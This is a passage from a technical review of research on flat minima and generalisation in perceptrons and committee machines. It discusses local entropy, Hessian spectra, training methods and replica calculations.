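Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2020), in *Wide flat minima and optimal generalization in classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, chose a problem in which a single weight vector with continuous entries is optimal, so they could measure the flatness around it directly. In the teacher-student perceptron, by contrast, the Bayes-optimal predictor is an average of solutions.

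The patterns come from two overlapping clouds of points, one for each label. A random vector v* sets the centres, and a pattern with label σ is

x = σv*/√N + √Δ·z

where z is standard normal noise. At Δ = 1, the centres are two standard deviations apart. Even a classifier that points exactly along v* errs on 15.9% of new patterns, because the clouds overlap.

If the two labels are equally common, the Bayes-optimal classifier is the sum of all training patterns, each multiplied by its label. The signal in this sum grows with the number of patterns and the noise grows with the square root of that number, so the sum's overlap with v* is √(α/(α + Δ)). At a load of α = 0.7 with Δ = 1, the overlap is 0.64 and the test error is 26.05%, which matches the value in the paper.

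The classifier is a single unit trained on a mean squared error plus a penalty of strength λ on the squared length of its weights. As λ grows, the minimum of this loss approaches the Bayes-optimal classifier. The researchers therefore took minima at several values of λ as reference points and used the Franz-Parisi method to calculate the local entropy around each one. Minima with lower test error had higher local entropy.

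The definition of a good neighbour matters here because the references misclassify some training patterns. In one version of the calculation, neighbours had to match the reference's own training error. This favours large λ, because a stronger penalty raises the reference's training error and so relaxes the standard for its neighbours. In the other version, the standard was the same for all references: the training error of the classifier along v*. The ranking did not change, so the relaxed standard cannot fully explain it.

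When one label is more common than the other, the unit also needs a bias, a constant added to its weighted sum. With 20% of labels equal to +1, training the bias together with the weights did not reach the Bayes-optimal error of 16.8% at any λ. Suitable values of the bias and λ did reach it, and they again gave the highest local entropy. For this case, the paper reports only the version of local entropy in which neighbours match the reference's training error.

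The researchers then calculated the test error of the barycentre of several coupled classifiers, each minimising the squared error with its weights held at a fixed length and at fixed angles to those of the others. When the labels were equally common, the barycentre of even three classifiers at wide angles came close to the optimum, and the result depended only weakly on the length of the weights. When the labels were not equally common, ten classifiers did as well as infinitely many. Simulations with 1,000 weights agreed with the theory.

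The best results came from copies almost at right angles to each other. Such copies do not share a small neighbourhood, so these results are better evidence for averaging than for flatness. Baldassi and colleagues do not expect the advantage of wide angles to carry over to deep networks. They also warn that the training loss is convex in this model, unlike in a committee machine.

### What carries over to a committee machine

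The 2015, 2020 and 2022 calculations of test error all describe networks with a single trained layer. For committee machines, the replica calculations of dense regions used random labels and so gave no test error. The 2022 paper studied a tree committee machine with a teacher, but only in simulations. Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta have since calculated curvature and test error together for a tree committee machine with smooth units, but curvature is a different measure of flatness from the density of solutions.

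The averaging step is the weakest when it moves to a committee machine. The barycentre of a single unit gives the same answer as the majority of solutions, but a committee machine applies a sign in every hidden unit before the vote. Suppose that on a new input the first of three hidden units outputs +1 in 95% of solutions and each of the other two does so in 45%. If the units vary independently from one solution to the next, a solution answers +1 with probability

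2 × 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.45² − 2 × 0.95 × 0.45² = 0.67

Two thirds of the solutions therefore output +1. In the barycentre, however, each hidden unit takes its own majority output, which gives +1, −1 and −1, so the network outputs −1. Averaging the weights discards the information that the first unit's output is the same in nearly all solutions, while the outputs of the other two are split almost evenly.

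The effect on test error can be estimated for a tree with very many sign units and a teacher of the same design. If every overlap between corresponding weight vectors is again 0.8, the hidden outputs of two solutions have an overlap of 0.59, and a typical solution has a test error of arccos(0.59)/π, or 29.9%. The barycentre's weight vectors have an overlap of 0.894 with the teacher's, so its hidden outputs have an overlap of 0.705 with the teacher's. The vote of all solutions averages hidden outputs instead of weights, which raises this overlap to 0.59/√0.59, or 0.768.

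| Network, with all overlaps 0.8 | One typical solution | Barycentre | Vote of all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign unit | 20.5% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Tree, very many sign units | 29.9% | 25.1% | 22.1% |

The barycentre still has a lower test error than a typical solution, but it achieves only about 60% of the possible gain. So in a committee machine, a solution at the centre of a dense region should predict better than a typical one, but no single set of weights obtained by averaging matches the vote.

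The estimate also assumes that the barycentre fits the training patterns, which may be false because the solutions of a committee machine do not form a convex set. This problem should be smaller inside a wide flat minimum than for solutions spread over the whole space.

In a fully connected machine, averaging two solutions that differ only in the order of their hidden units gives the swapped units identical weights, so the units have to be matched first.

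### Typical solutions of fully connected networks

Theory is more developed for typical solutions than for dense regions. Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, calculated the test error of typical solutions in fully connected networks with many hidden units but far more inputs. The teacher and student have the same architecture and the same fixed second-layer weights. The theory covers smooth and ReLU hidden units, and both regression and classification. The student minimises a training loss with a penalty on the size of its weights.

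The calculation assumes replica symmetry, and its equations have three kinds of solution, which correspond to different states of the trained network:

- In the permutation-symmetric state, each student unit is equally related to every teacher unit, so no unit has a role of its own.
- In the specialised state, each student unit aligns with one particular teacher unit, and the test error becomes low.
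- In the memorisation state, the hidden units of different students align with each other but not with any particular teacher unit. These students fit the training data and predict poorly.

Averaging does not help in the memorisation state. The perceptron example used R = q, which holds when the student's assumptions match how the teacher was generated. Minimising a loss with an arbitrary weight penalty breaks this match. Two students can then be similar because they make the same errors, which averaging does not remove. In the formula R/√q, a large q is useful only if R is also large.

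The best weight penalty depends on the amount of data. With few patterns, a strong penalty keeps the network in the permutation-symmetric state, whose test error is then close to Bayes-optimal. Once the load is high enough for specialisation, the penalty has to drop sharply, although one that is too weak leads to memorisation.

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues compared the theory with networks of 10 hidden units and 500 inputs that learned to predict noise-free numbers. At low loads, gradient descent from random starting weights had the same test error as typical minima of the loss, which were in the memorisation state. The Bayes-optimal error is zero from a load of 1 upwards, but gradient descent reached the specialised state only at a load of about 2.3 for ReLUs and 2.5 for the smooth error function, well above the loads at which the theory predicts that state.

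"Typical" here refers to minima of a smooth loss with a weight penalty, not to solutions drawn uniformly at random. Such minima can lie in dense regions, as some minima of the cross-entropy do in the binary perceptron, so the agreement at low loads is consistent with the finding that algorithms reach atypical solutions of the binary perceptron.

The delay at higher loads may also involve atypical solutions. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues suspect that gradient descent is drawn to rare weight settings that their theory leaves out. If they are right, these settings worsen prediction by keeping the network from specialising. The researchers did not measure how flat the loss is around these settings.

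## Experiments that compare flatness with test error

The evidence that flat solutions generalise better in committee machines comes mainly from three experiments, from 2019, 2020 and 2022. In all three, flatter networks had lower test error. But their flatness differed because they were trained by different methods or had different numbers of weights, and either of these could affect test error directly.

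### Dresses and coats

Baldassi and colleagues followed their 2019 comparison on random patterns with a task where prediction was possible. They trained a fully connected machine with 784 inputs and 9 hidden units to distinguish dresses from coats in Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used only 500 training pictures, a load of 0.07, so it was easy to fit the pictures perfectly but hard to predict well. They set each pixel to +1 or −1 by comparing it with the picture's median brightness, and left out very bright and very dark pictures to make the task harder.

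The experiment used four methods, each run 50 times: plain least-action learning, its coupled version with 20 copies, and gradient descent with the fast and the slow schedule. Focusing belief propagation was left out because it did not converge on these images.

Belief propagation could still measure the local entropy around the solutions that the other methods found, and the ranking was similar to the one for random patterns. Plain least-action learning found by far the narrowest solutions, and slow gradient descent found flatter ones than fast gradient descent.

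The curves extend to a distance of 0.3, where corresponding weight vectors are 46° apart, compared with 14° for random patterns. The lowest value on the plot is −0.018 per weight. With 7,056 weights, about one neighbour in e^127 fits all 500 pictures. Spread evenly over the pictures, this equals a 78% chance of getting each one right. Random guessing would give −0.049 per weight.

The researchers then plotted each network's test error against the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, with the same smoothing (β = 90) for every method. The plot covers eigenvalues up to 20,000 and test errors from 4% to 22%. Networks with smaller eigenvalues tended to have lower test error, but they did not report a correlation coefficient.

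They also replaced a random fraction of the pixels in each training picture with random values and counted how many pictures the networks still classified correctly. They treat this as a rough substitute for test error that needs no test pictures. The results agreed with the local entropy curves, and slow gradient descent and coupled least-action learning performed almost identically.

### The same pictures with shuffled pixels

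As a control, Baldassi and colleagues shuffled each pixel separately across the pictures. This kept each pixel's average value but removed the shapes, and with them all information about the labels. A network can still fit these pictures, but it can only guess the labels of new ones. They made five shuffled data sets and ran each method ten times on each.

The largest eigenvalues hardly changed. The local entropies were somewhat lower overall, and the methods kept nearly the same order. Only coupled least-action learning did somewhat worse relative to gradient descent, possibly because the researchers had to reduce its learning rate and coupling to keep it stable.

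This control shows that a method that finds flat solutions finds them whether or not the data contain anything to learn. The largest eigenvalue can be nearly the same for real pictures, where the test error is far below 50%, and for shuffled ones, where the error is exactly 50%. At best, flatness can therefore rank solutions to the same problem, and it is a poor guide to the test error itself.

### Gradient methods that seek flat regions

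In 2020, Pittorino and colleagues compared five training methods on the same network and the same two classes of clothing, with 50 random restarts each. Two methods used ordinary gradient descent, one on a fast schedule and one on a slow schedule. Two used replicated gradient descent with ten coupled copies, where the coupling grew quickly in one and slowly in the other. The fifth was Entropy-SGD.

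They measured local entropy by belief propagation and local energy by randomly perturbing the weights. Ordinary gradient descent found flatter solutions with the slow schedule, and the methods designed to seek flat regions found flatter ones still. The five recipes fell in the same order on local entropy, local energy and test error. If flatness and test error were unrelated, the chance of the two orders matching would be 1 in 120, so the match is unlikely to be luck.

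Pittorino and colleagues recognised that the link between flatness and test error might appear only with methods that seek flatness. So they trained the same machine by fast gradient descent with different amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. More dropout gave higher local entropy and lower test error.

### The same methods on deep networks

The team then tested the flatness-seeking methods on standard image classifiers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and Tiny ImageNet is a harder collection. The table gives the test error in per cent.

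| Data | Network | Ordinary gradient descent | Replicated, same total data | Entropy-SGD, same total data | Replicated, three times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SmallConvNet | 16.5 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 2.1 | 2.2 | not tested | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | PyramidNet | 13.8 | 13.5 | not tested | 12.7 |
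| CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet-B0 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 45.2 | 41.5 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 41.4 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 38.9 |

With the same number of passes through the data, replicated gradient descent did better than the ordinary method in six cases out of eight and was 0.1 points worse in the other two. Entropy-SGD was better in all six of its cases. The gains in the last column are larger, but there each of the three copies processed as much data as the ordinary network, so part of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

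Nobody can calculate local entropy for networks of this size, so Pittorino and colleagues measured local energy instead. For ResNet-18, training error rose less for solutions found by flatness-seeking methods than for ordinary ones over a wide range of disturbances. Results for the other architectures were generally similar.

Flatness correlates with test error only when the networks being compared have nearly the same training error before their weights are perturbed. When the training errors differed, the team found no correlation. This matters for large networks, whose training often stops before they fit every example.

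A last test used 14 networks from a public competition on predicting test error. All had the same convolutional architecture and were trained on CIFAR-10 without any flatness-seeking method. They differed in dropout, batch size and weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The correlation between local energy and test error was 0.90. Pittorino and colleagues warn that such comparisons make sense only within one architecture, because the landscape can change completely from one to another.

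### A tree machine with more weights than it needs

In 2022, Baldassi and colleagues studied the effect of network size in a tree machine with 9 hidden units and continuous weights. As in their overparameterised perceptron, the teacher was a single sign unit, here with 2,001 inputs, and the student saw those inputs only through fixed random features. They kept the training set at 10,005 patterns, or five per teacher input, and varied the number of features, which changed the number of weights. Because the inputs are random and the machine is a tree, they could use focusing belief propagation this time, as well as stochastic gradient descent.

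Both methods solved fewer than half of the training sets when the network had fewer than about 3,600 weights (a load of 2.8 patterns per weight).

The researchers also ran gradient descent five times on each training set and measured the overlap between the solutions. The overlap rose as the network shrank but was still far from 1 when the algorithms stopped working. In a convex problem, the set of solutions shrinks to a single point at the threshold and the overlap reaches 1. The lower overlap here suggests that smaller networks may also have solutions, but that the algorithms cannot find them.

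Baldassi and colleagues take 0.36 as a plausible estimate of where the robust solutions appear. The experiment alone cannot rule out that this value reflects a limit of the methods, since gradient descent made at most 700 passes through the data and focusing belief propagation is only approximate for the committee machine.

Test error fell steadily as the number of weights grew. Randomly perturbing the weights of networks with about 4,000 and about 13,500 weights showed that the smaller networks had sharper solutions, though all the solutions were flat under small perturbations. Focusing belief propagation found flatter solutions than gradient descent, with slightly lower test error.

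The improvement with size is weak evidence that flatness helps generalisation, because a student with more features can also average out more of their noise, which would lower test error even if flatness stayed the same. Comparing the two algorithms at a fixed size is more useful, but this covers only two methods and the difference in test error is small. Gradient descent also stopped at its first solution, while focusing belief propagation continued until its copies merged.

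The paper repeated the size experiment on deeper networks, including one with five hidden layers that learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Starting this network from weights that had already fitted random labels led to a different final test error than starting it from random weights. Solutions near the threshold were already robust to disturbances, and those of larger networks were flatter. The solutions of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 were also flat and far apart.

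Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) extended the geometric part of this work in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, which explored a tree committee machine with random labels. They used hybrid Monte Carlo, which takes long steps guided by the gradient but still visits weight settings with known probabilities. The results therefore depend less on the choice of training algorithm. Near the threshold where perfect fits become possible, the low-loss region was spiky, and the spikes could trap the sampler. With many more weights than patterns, the region was entirely flat and easy to sample. Both results held for realistic, correlated inputs. Test error can't be measured with random labels, so the study supports the account of how flatness changes with size but can't test whether flatness is linked to prediction.

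### What else differs between the methods

The main weakness of the committee-machine experiments is that the researchers varied flatness by changing the training method. A training method can also affect test error in ways that don't involve flatness, and a plot that combines several methods can hide these effects.

Suppose one method gives networks with an average largest eigenvalue of about 2,000 and an average test error of about 8%, and another gives averages of about 12,000 and 14%. Within each method, the two quantities vary independently, with standard deviations of 1,000 and 1 percentage point. The correlation over all the networks is 0.93, although flatness does not predict test error within either method. Running each method 50 times makes the averages more precise, but there are still only two methods to compare.

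The methods in the clothing experiments differed in much more than flatness:

- **Training time.** Plain least-action learning needed about 61 passes through the data, fast gradient descent about 460 and slow gradient descent about 3,570.
- **Stopping rule.** Some methods stopped at the first perfect fit, while others kept training afterwards.
- **Averaging.** The coupled methods pull several copies together, and averaging solutions can lower test error even when the copies are too far apart to share a flat region.
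- **Weight norm.** The slow schedule raises β and γ, which stand in for the length of the weight vectors, more gradually.

Dropout does not remove the problem, because people use it to lower test error. The same is true of weight decay, one of the settings that varied among the 14 competition networks.

The experiments also covered only a few small tasks. The 2019 and 2020 experiments on committee machines both used the same pair of clothing classes and 500 training pictures, so their agreement does more to confirm the result for that task than to show that it holds for others.

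### Changing flatness more directly

A cleaner test would change only flatness. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) came closer to this by using sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most and then trains with the gradient at that point. Its tasks show grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to predict new ones.

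Harwani trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 97 or 113, using sharpness-aware minimisation, weight decay, both or neither, with five random starts for each. Sharpness-aware minimisation alone made the networks much flatter, but they kept memorising the training examples. Weight decay alone led to correct predictions on new examples. Adding sharpness-aware minimisation to weight decay made the networks predict new examples correctly up to four times sooner, counted in passes through the data, although each pass takes more computation.

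Harwani also built two networks that show why flatness can fail to distinguish memorising from learning. The inputs have d entries of ±1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. One network has a ReLU unit for each training example that responds only to that example, so it outputs 0 on every new input. The other has four units, one for each combination of the first two entries, and is always right. At the same weight scale r, both have a Hessian with trace

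r² + (d + 1)/r²

For d = 10 and r = 1, the trace is 12 for both networks, so it does not distinguish them. But with 100 training examples, the sum of all squared weights, including the units' thresholds, is 9,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the other.

This matters for the committee machine because the slow schedule produces both flatter solutions and slower growth of the effective weight norm, so comparing it with the fast schedule cannot show which of the two lowers the test error. Harwani's evidence is also limited, because it concerns curvature rather than local entropy, and because a committee machine of sign units computes the same function whatever the length of its weight vectors.

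The choice of loss can also make a network that generalises poorly look flat. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that with the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, networks can fit all their training data and be arbitrarily flat, so flatness alone does not guarantee generalisation. It does give a guarantee when the network's predictions are also not too confident. The second derivative of this loss is 0.20 for a pattern with an output of 1 on the correct side and 0.00005 for an output of 10, so scaling up the outputs flattens the landscape without changing any predicted class. The committee-machine experiments largely avoid this problem because they fix the length of the weight vectors, count errors for local entropy and use the same smoothing for every Hessian.

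### Where the noise in training leads

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) studied how the noise in stochastic gradient descent affects flatness in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and joined pairs of solutions by low-loss paths. The curvature was higher in the middle of the paths than at the ends. Networks constrained to a path drifted towards its flatter ends, even where the loss rose slightly. The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates.

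A simple model explains the drift. Noise keeps pushing the network up the walls of a valley, and walls with higher curvature g push back harder. If g changes slowly along the valley floor, the time spent at each place is proportional to 1/√g, so the network spends about a third as long where the walls are ten times as curved. Batch size and learning rate can therefore change flatness without using test data.

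*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) follows one noisy training run and switches to noise-free gradient descent at several checkpoints, so that each branch settles into the nearest valley. Branches from later checkpoints reached flatter valleys and predicted better on test data. All the branches share one network and one final training method, which removes some of the differences that affect the committee-machine experiments. However, later branches had trained longer with noise, so the design does not completely isolate the effect of flatness.

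The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls the relationship between flatness and generalisation subtle, but concludes that the study of training dynamics ultimately supports the case for flat minima. Annesi and colleagues studied the tree committee machine with a teacher, varying the number of training patterns instead of the training method. They found that the link between flatness and generalisation depends on the task and on the number of patterns per weight.

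## Curvature and test error when a committee machine learns from a teacher

A solvable model lets researchers calculate curvature and test error over a range of conditions, not just for networks that someone has trained. In September 2026, Annesi and colleagues calculated both for a tree committee machine that learns from a teacher. Flatter minima had lower test error when the machine had many weights per pattern, but with fewer weights per pattern the relation sometimes vanished or reversed.

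### The model and its two tasks

The teacher and the student are trees with the same N weights and K hidden units. Each hidden unit applies the error function erf, a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, in place of the sign. If sₗ is the weighted sum in unit l, scaled so that its variance equals the unit's average squared weight, the output is

ŷ = (1/√K) Σₗ cₗ · erf(sₗ)

The fixed second-layer weights cₗ sum to zero and have an average square of 1, as when half are +1 and half are −1. The student uses the same cₗ as the teacher and learns only the first layer. The inputs and the teacher's weights come from a standard normal distribution.

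In the regression task, the label y is the teacher's output, and in the classification task it is only the sign of that output. In both, the student minimises

loss = (1/α) Σ ½(y − ŷ)² + (λ/2) Σ w²

where the first sum runs over the patterns and the second over the weights. The penalty λ discourages long weight vectors.

This square loss suits regression better than classification. In classification it pushes the student's output towards exactly +1 or −1, but the teacher's output, before its sign is taken, has a bell-shaped distribution with variance 0.46. A student with the teacher's weights would therefore classify every pattern correctly but still have an average loss of 0.19 per pattern. Annesi and colleagues used the square loss anyway because it let them do the integrals exactly, and they note that other losses may classify better.

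### From overlaps to test error

To study the minima, the analysis gives each weight setting a probability proportional to e^(−β·loss) and lets β go to infinity, so that only settings with the lowest loss remain. The replica calculation then describes a typical minimum with a few numbers. The two that determine test error are Q, the student's average squared weight, and r, the average product of corresponding student and teacher weights. The calculation takes N and the number of patterns to infinity first, then K.

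With many hidden units, the outputs of student and teacher on a new input are jointly Gaussian, so the test error depends only on their variances and their covariance. For erf units there is a closed formula. If two weighted sums have variances a and b and covariance c, the average product of the units' outputs is

k(a, b, c) = (2/π) · arcsin[2c / √((1 + 2a)(1 + 2b))]

The teacher's output then has variance T = k(1, 1, 1), the student's has variance S = k(Q, Q, Q), and their covariance is C = k(1, Q, r). The two test errors are

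regression: (T + S − 2C)/2  and  classification: arccos(C/√(TS))/π

Regression error is half the mean squared difference between the two outputs, and classification error is the probability that their signs differ.

Suppose the student's squared norm is 1 and its overlap with the teacher is 0.9. Then T and S both equal (2/π)·arcsin(2/3) ≈ 0.465, and C equals (2/π)·arcsin(0.6) ≈ 0.410. The regression error is 0.055 and the classification error is 15.6%. With sign units, a very wide tree at the same overlap would misclassify 24.7% of new inputs.

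The length of the student's weight vectors also matters, much more in regression than in classification:

| Squared norm Q | Normalised overlap with the teacher | Regression error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.055 | 0.156 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.062 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.094 | 0.173 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.465 | 0.5 |

A student whose weights are all zero always outputs 0 and has a regression error of 0.232, half that of an unrelated student with the teacher's norm. A student with little information about the teacher therefore does better with short weight vectors, and the penalty λ shrinks the weights.

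### The spectrum of the Hessian

Each pattern adds two terms to the Hessian of the data part of the loss. The first comes from the slopes of the hidden units and never reduces the curvature. The second is the student's error on the pattern multiplied by the curvature of the hidden units, so it can have either sign and vanishes when the student fits the pattern exactly.

To find the eigenvalues hᵢ of this matrix, Annesi and colleagues calculated the function

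R(z) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/(z − hᵢ)

whose behaviour near the real axis gives the density of eigenvalues. They wrote R as the derivative of the logarithm of a determinant and averaged it with a second replica calculation. The set-up resembles the Franz-Parisi method, with an auxiliary vector in the place of the neighbouring solutions. For the square loss, R satisfies a cubic equation,

1 + a₁R + a₂R² + a₃R³ = 0

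The equation's coefficients depend on the load, on Q and r, and on the overlaps between students. The first two coefficients also depend on z. If the equation has three real roots at some z, there are no eigenvalues at that z. If it has one real root and a complex pair, the density of eigenvalues at z is the absolute value of the pair's imaginary part divided by π. The edges of the spectrum are the values of z where the equation switches between these two cases.

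A student that fits every pattern exactly is a simple example. Its errors are zero, so a₃ vanishes and the equation becomes quadratic. Solving it gives eigenvalues between

m(1 − 1/√α)²  and  m(1 + 1/√α)²,  with m = 4/(π√(1 + 4Q))

where m is the mean curvature. At loads below 1, a further fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, because each pattern adds curvature in only one direction and there are fewer patterns than weights.

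The team compared these predictions with gradient descent on machines with 2,000 weights and 20 hidden units. At each load they drew 20 random teachers and trained a student on each teacher's patterns for up to 100,000 steps. They measured the test error on 10,000 new inputs and computed all 2,000 eigenvalues of the Hessian. Theory and simulation agreed closely in both tasks. The only visible discrepancy was in the detailed shape of the spectrum when the minima form clusters, where the team suspects that gradient descent settles extremely slowly.

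This agreement is a little surprising, since gradient descent on tree committee machines with random labels seems to move towards highly atypical solutions. Here, the predictions for typical minima of the loss describe the solutions gradient descent finds.

### Regression

In regression the calculation stays replica-symmetric at every load, although no theorem guarantees this for a non-convex loss. The student behaves much like a linear model trained with a weight penalty. If λ is small, the test error drops close to zero once there are more patterns than weights, and the student recovers the teacher almost completely.

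Annesi and colleagues varied the load and plotted the test error against the mean curvature, the largest eigenvalue and the lowest eigenvalue. For every λ they tried, the mean curvature and the largest eigenvalue fell together with the test error. The lowest eigenvalue did so only at loads below 1, and more clearly for larger λ. At loads above 1, it moved in the opposite direction to the test error.

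The formula for an exact fit suggests why. A penalised student has short weight vectors when patterns are scarce, and they lengthen as it learns more about the teacher. As Q rises from 0 to 1, the mean curvature m falls from 1.27 to 0.57, because longer vectors push more inputs into the nearly flat parts of the erf curve. The largest eigenvalue falls for the same reason, and because the factor (1 + 1/√α)² shrinks as patterns are added.

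With fewer patterns than weights and a small λ, the student fits nearly all the patterns, so the lowest eigenvalue stays near 0 whatever the test error. Above a load of α = 1, the factor (1 − 1/√α)² grows with each added pattern while the test error keeps falling.

### Classification

Classification has up to three phases, depending on λ. With few patterns per weight, the calculation is replica-symmetric for every λ, and all three measures of curvature fall as the test error falls, as they do in regression.

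At intermediate loads, if λ is small enough, replica symmetry breaks and the minima form clusters within clusters. The team approximated this structure with one step of symmetry breaking. Repeating the calculation with 20 steps for λ = 0.001 changed the norm Q slightly and left the other quantities practically the same. In this phase, curvature and test error are essentially uncorrelated.

With still more patterns, the student enters a recovery phase in which a single minimum close to the teacher dominates and the test error drops sharply. For λ = 0.001, the norm and overlap jump at the transition. For larger λ the change is gradual, and for λ large enough the clustered phase never appears. In the recovery phase the correlation can reverse, so that flatter minima have higher test error.

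| Task and load | Mean curvature | Largest eigenvalue | Lowest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, load below 1 | falls with test error | falls with test error | falls with test error, more clearly for larger λ |
| Regression, load above 1 | falls with test error | falls with test error | rises as test error falls |
| Classification, few patterns | falls with test error | falls with test error | falls with test error |
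| Classification, clustered phase | no clear relation | no clear relation | fixed at −λ |
| Classification, recovery phase | can reverse | can reverse | can reverse |

The researchers judged these relations by looking at the plots and gave no correlation coefficients. For classification they examined three values of λ.

The Hessian in these calculations leaves out the weight penalty, which adds λ to every eigenvalue. At a minimum of the full loss, no eigenvalue of the full Hessian can be negative, so no eigenvalue of the data part can be below −λ. In the clustered phase, the lowest eigenvalue of the data part is exactly −λ. With λ = 0.001 it is −0.001 throughout the phase, and the simulations confirm this. The full loss therefore has directions with zero curvature, and physicists call such minima marginal. Since the lowest eigenvalue is constant within the phase while the test error varies,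 it cannot predict the test error there.

In the recovery phase, the simulated spectra also contain K eigenvalues that are separate from the rest and lower. Their eigenvectors point largely along the teacher's weights. The calculation cannot detect them because their share of the spectrum (20 eigenvalues out of 2,000, or 1%) goes to zero as N grows. The comparison between theory and simulation leaves them out and reports the lowest eigenvalue of the main body, so the "lowest eigenvalue" in this phase is not the curvature of the softest direction.

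Annesi and colleagues leave the origin of the outliers open, but a simple calculation for regression shows one way they can arise. With unlimited data and each cₗ equal to ±1, the curvature at the teacher's weights is 0.569 in almost every direction but only 0.114 along a hidden unit's own weight vector. Lengthening that vector hardly changes the unit's output when the sum is near 0 or so large that erf has levelled off. There is one such direction for each of the K hidden units. In classification, the student's errors add another term to the curvature, so this can only be part of the explanation.

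### Why this does not refute the earlier results

The earlier experiments compared different solutions for the same training data. Annesi and colleagues instead follow the typical minimum as the data change, and more data can alter the curvature without altering the solution. The teacher's own weights make this plain. In regression they always fit perfectly and have zero test error, yet the formula for an exact fit gives them a very different spectrum at each load:

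| Patterns per weight | Lowest eigenvalue | Mean | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.569 | 5.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.569 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 0.569 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 0.320 | 0.569 | 0.89 |

Any correlation along such a sequence mixes the effect of the solution with that of averaging over more patterns. The researchers say that their results may not carry over to a fixed data set, and they leave comparing different minima at the same load to future work.

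The loads also differ. The committee machines trained to tell dresses from coats, whose largest eigenvalues tended to fall with test error, had about 14 weights per pattern. The new calculation also finds that curvature and test error fall together in this regime. The relationship reverses when there are many patterns per weight, which those experiments did not cover.

The calculation also describes typical minima of a penalised loss, whereas the theory of wide flat minima concerns rare solutions. A typical minimum of the penalised loss may still be unusual among perfect fits, because when many perfect fits exist, a small λ selects the shortest, which need not resemble one drawn at random. But if the loss has rare minima that are flatter and predict better, the calculation would miss them.

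The largest Hessian eigenvalue at a minimum can rise a hundredfold while the logarithm of the volume per weight barely changes. Near a minimum with positive eigenvalues hᵢ, the volume of the region where the loss stays below a small limit is proportional to the product of 1/√hᵢ over all directions. In a machine with 2,000 weights, multiplying one eigenvalue by 100 lowers the logarithm of this volume by only 0.001 per weight, while doubling every eigenvalue lowers it by 0.35. In the 2019 comparison of training methods, local entropy and the largest eigenvalue ranked the solutions in the same order, but they may not do so at other loads or for smooth units.

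### Can the flattest solution be a bad one?

*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) determines whether, for a fixed training set, a solution that predicts badly can be among the flattest of all perfect fits. It considers two-layer networks whose second-layer weights are trainable. The labels follow a multi-index model, so they depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional Gaussian input. There are as many patterns as input dimensions, d, and at least as many hidden units as patterns.

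The rescaling objection applies again when the second layer is trainable, so they measure each solution at its flattest rescaling. If a ReLU unit has outgoing weight a and an incoming vector of length 1, and rescaling multiplies that vector by t, the unit adds about t²/2 + a²d/(2t²) to the trace of the Hessian. The minimum over t is |a|√d, so the flattest solution is roughly the one that fits the data with the smallest sum of |a| over the hidden units.

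Vardhan and colleagues then considered solutions whose hidden units point almost at right angles to the directions that matter. The outputs of these units are nearly independent of the labels, so fitting the labels requires much larger outgoing weights. For ReLU units, the trace of such a solution is larger than the minimum by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of patterns, up to logarithmic terms. With 10,000 patterns the factor is of order 100, and no rescaling removes it.

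They also proved that the flattest solutions predict well when the labels are a sum of functions that each depend on one direction of the input. The proof assumes that the network can represent the rule almost exactly and that there is almost no label noise. With 1,000 patterns and 2,000 hidden units, the noise has to be below roughly 0.0007 of the signal. With more noise, every perfect fit needs large outgoing weights, so good and bad solutions become equally sharp.

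The experiments used 100 inputs, 500 patterns and 5,000 hidden units. For most rules, the flattest solutions had low test error. This did not hold for ReLU units learning a ReLU rule with a single relevant direction, where some of the flattest solutions had high test error, or for a rule that a two-layer network of this kind cannot represent.

Whether the flattest solutions predict well also depends on the distribution of the inputs. Vardhan and colleagues cite earlier work that constructed examples in which some of the flattest solutions predict badly. In one, a two-layer network has to learn the exclusive-or of inputs that are all +1 or −1. On such data a hidden unit can respond to only one training example, as in the memorising network that Harwani built. The Gaussian inputs that Vardhan and colleagues use almost never allow this.

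These theorems concern only the flattest solutions and a specific class of bad ones. They do not imply that the flatter of two ordinary solutions predicts better, and they do not provide an algorithm for finding the flattest solutions.

### The loss function matters

Under the logistic loss, unlike the square loss, a network can look flat merely because it is confident. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* contains an explicit construction with a single input and n equally spaced patterns. For any labels at all, even random ones, there is a network whose output is γ on the correct side for every pattern. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is at most a constant times

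(n²γ + 1) · e^(−γ)

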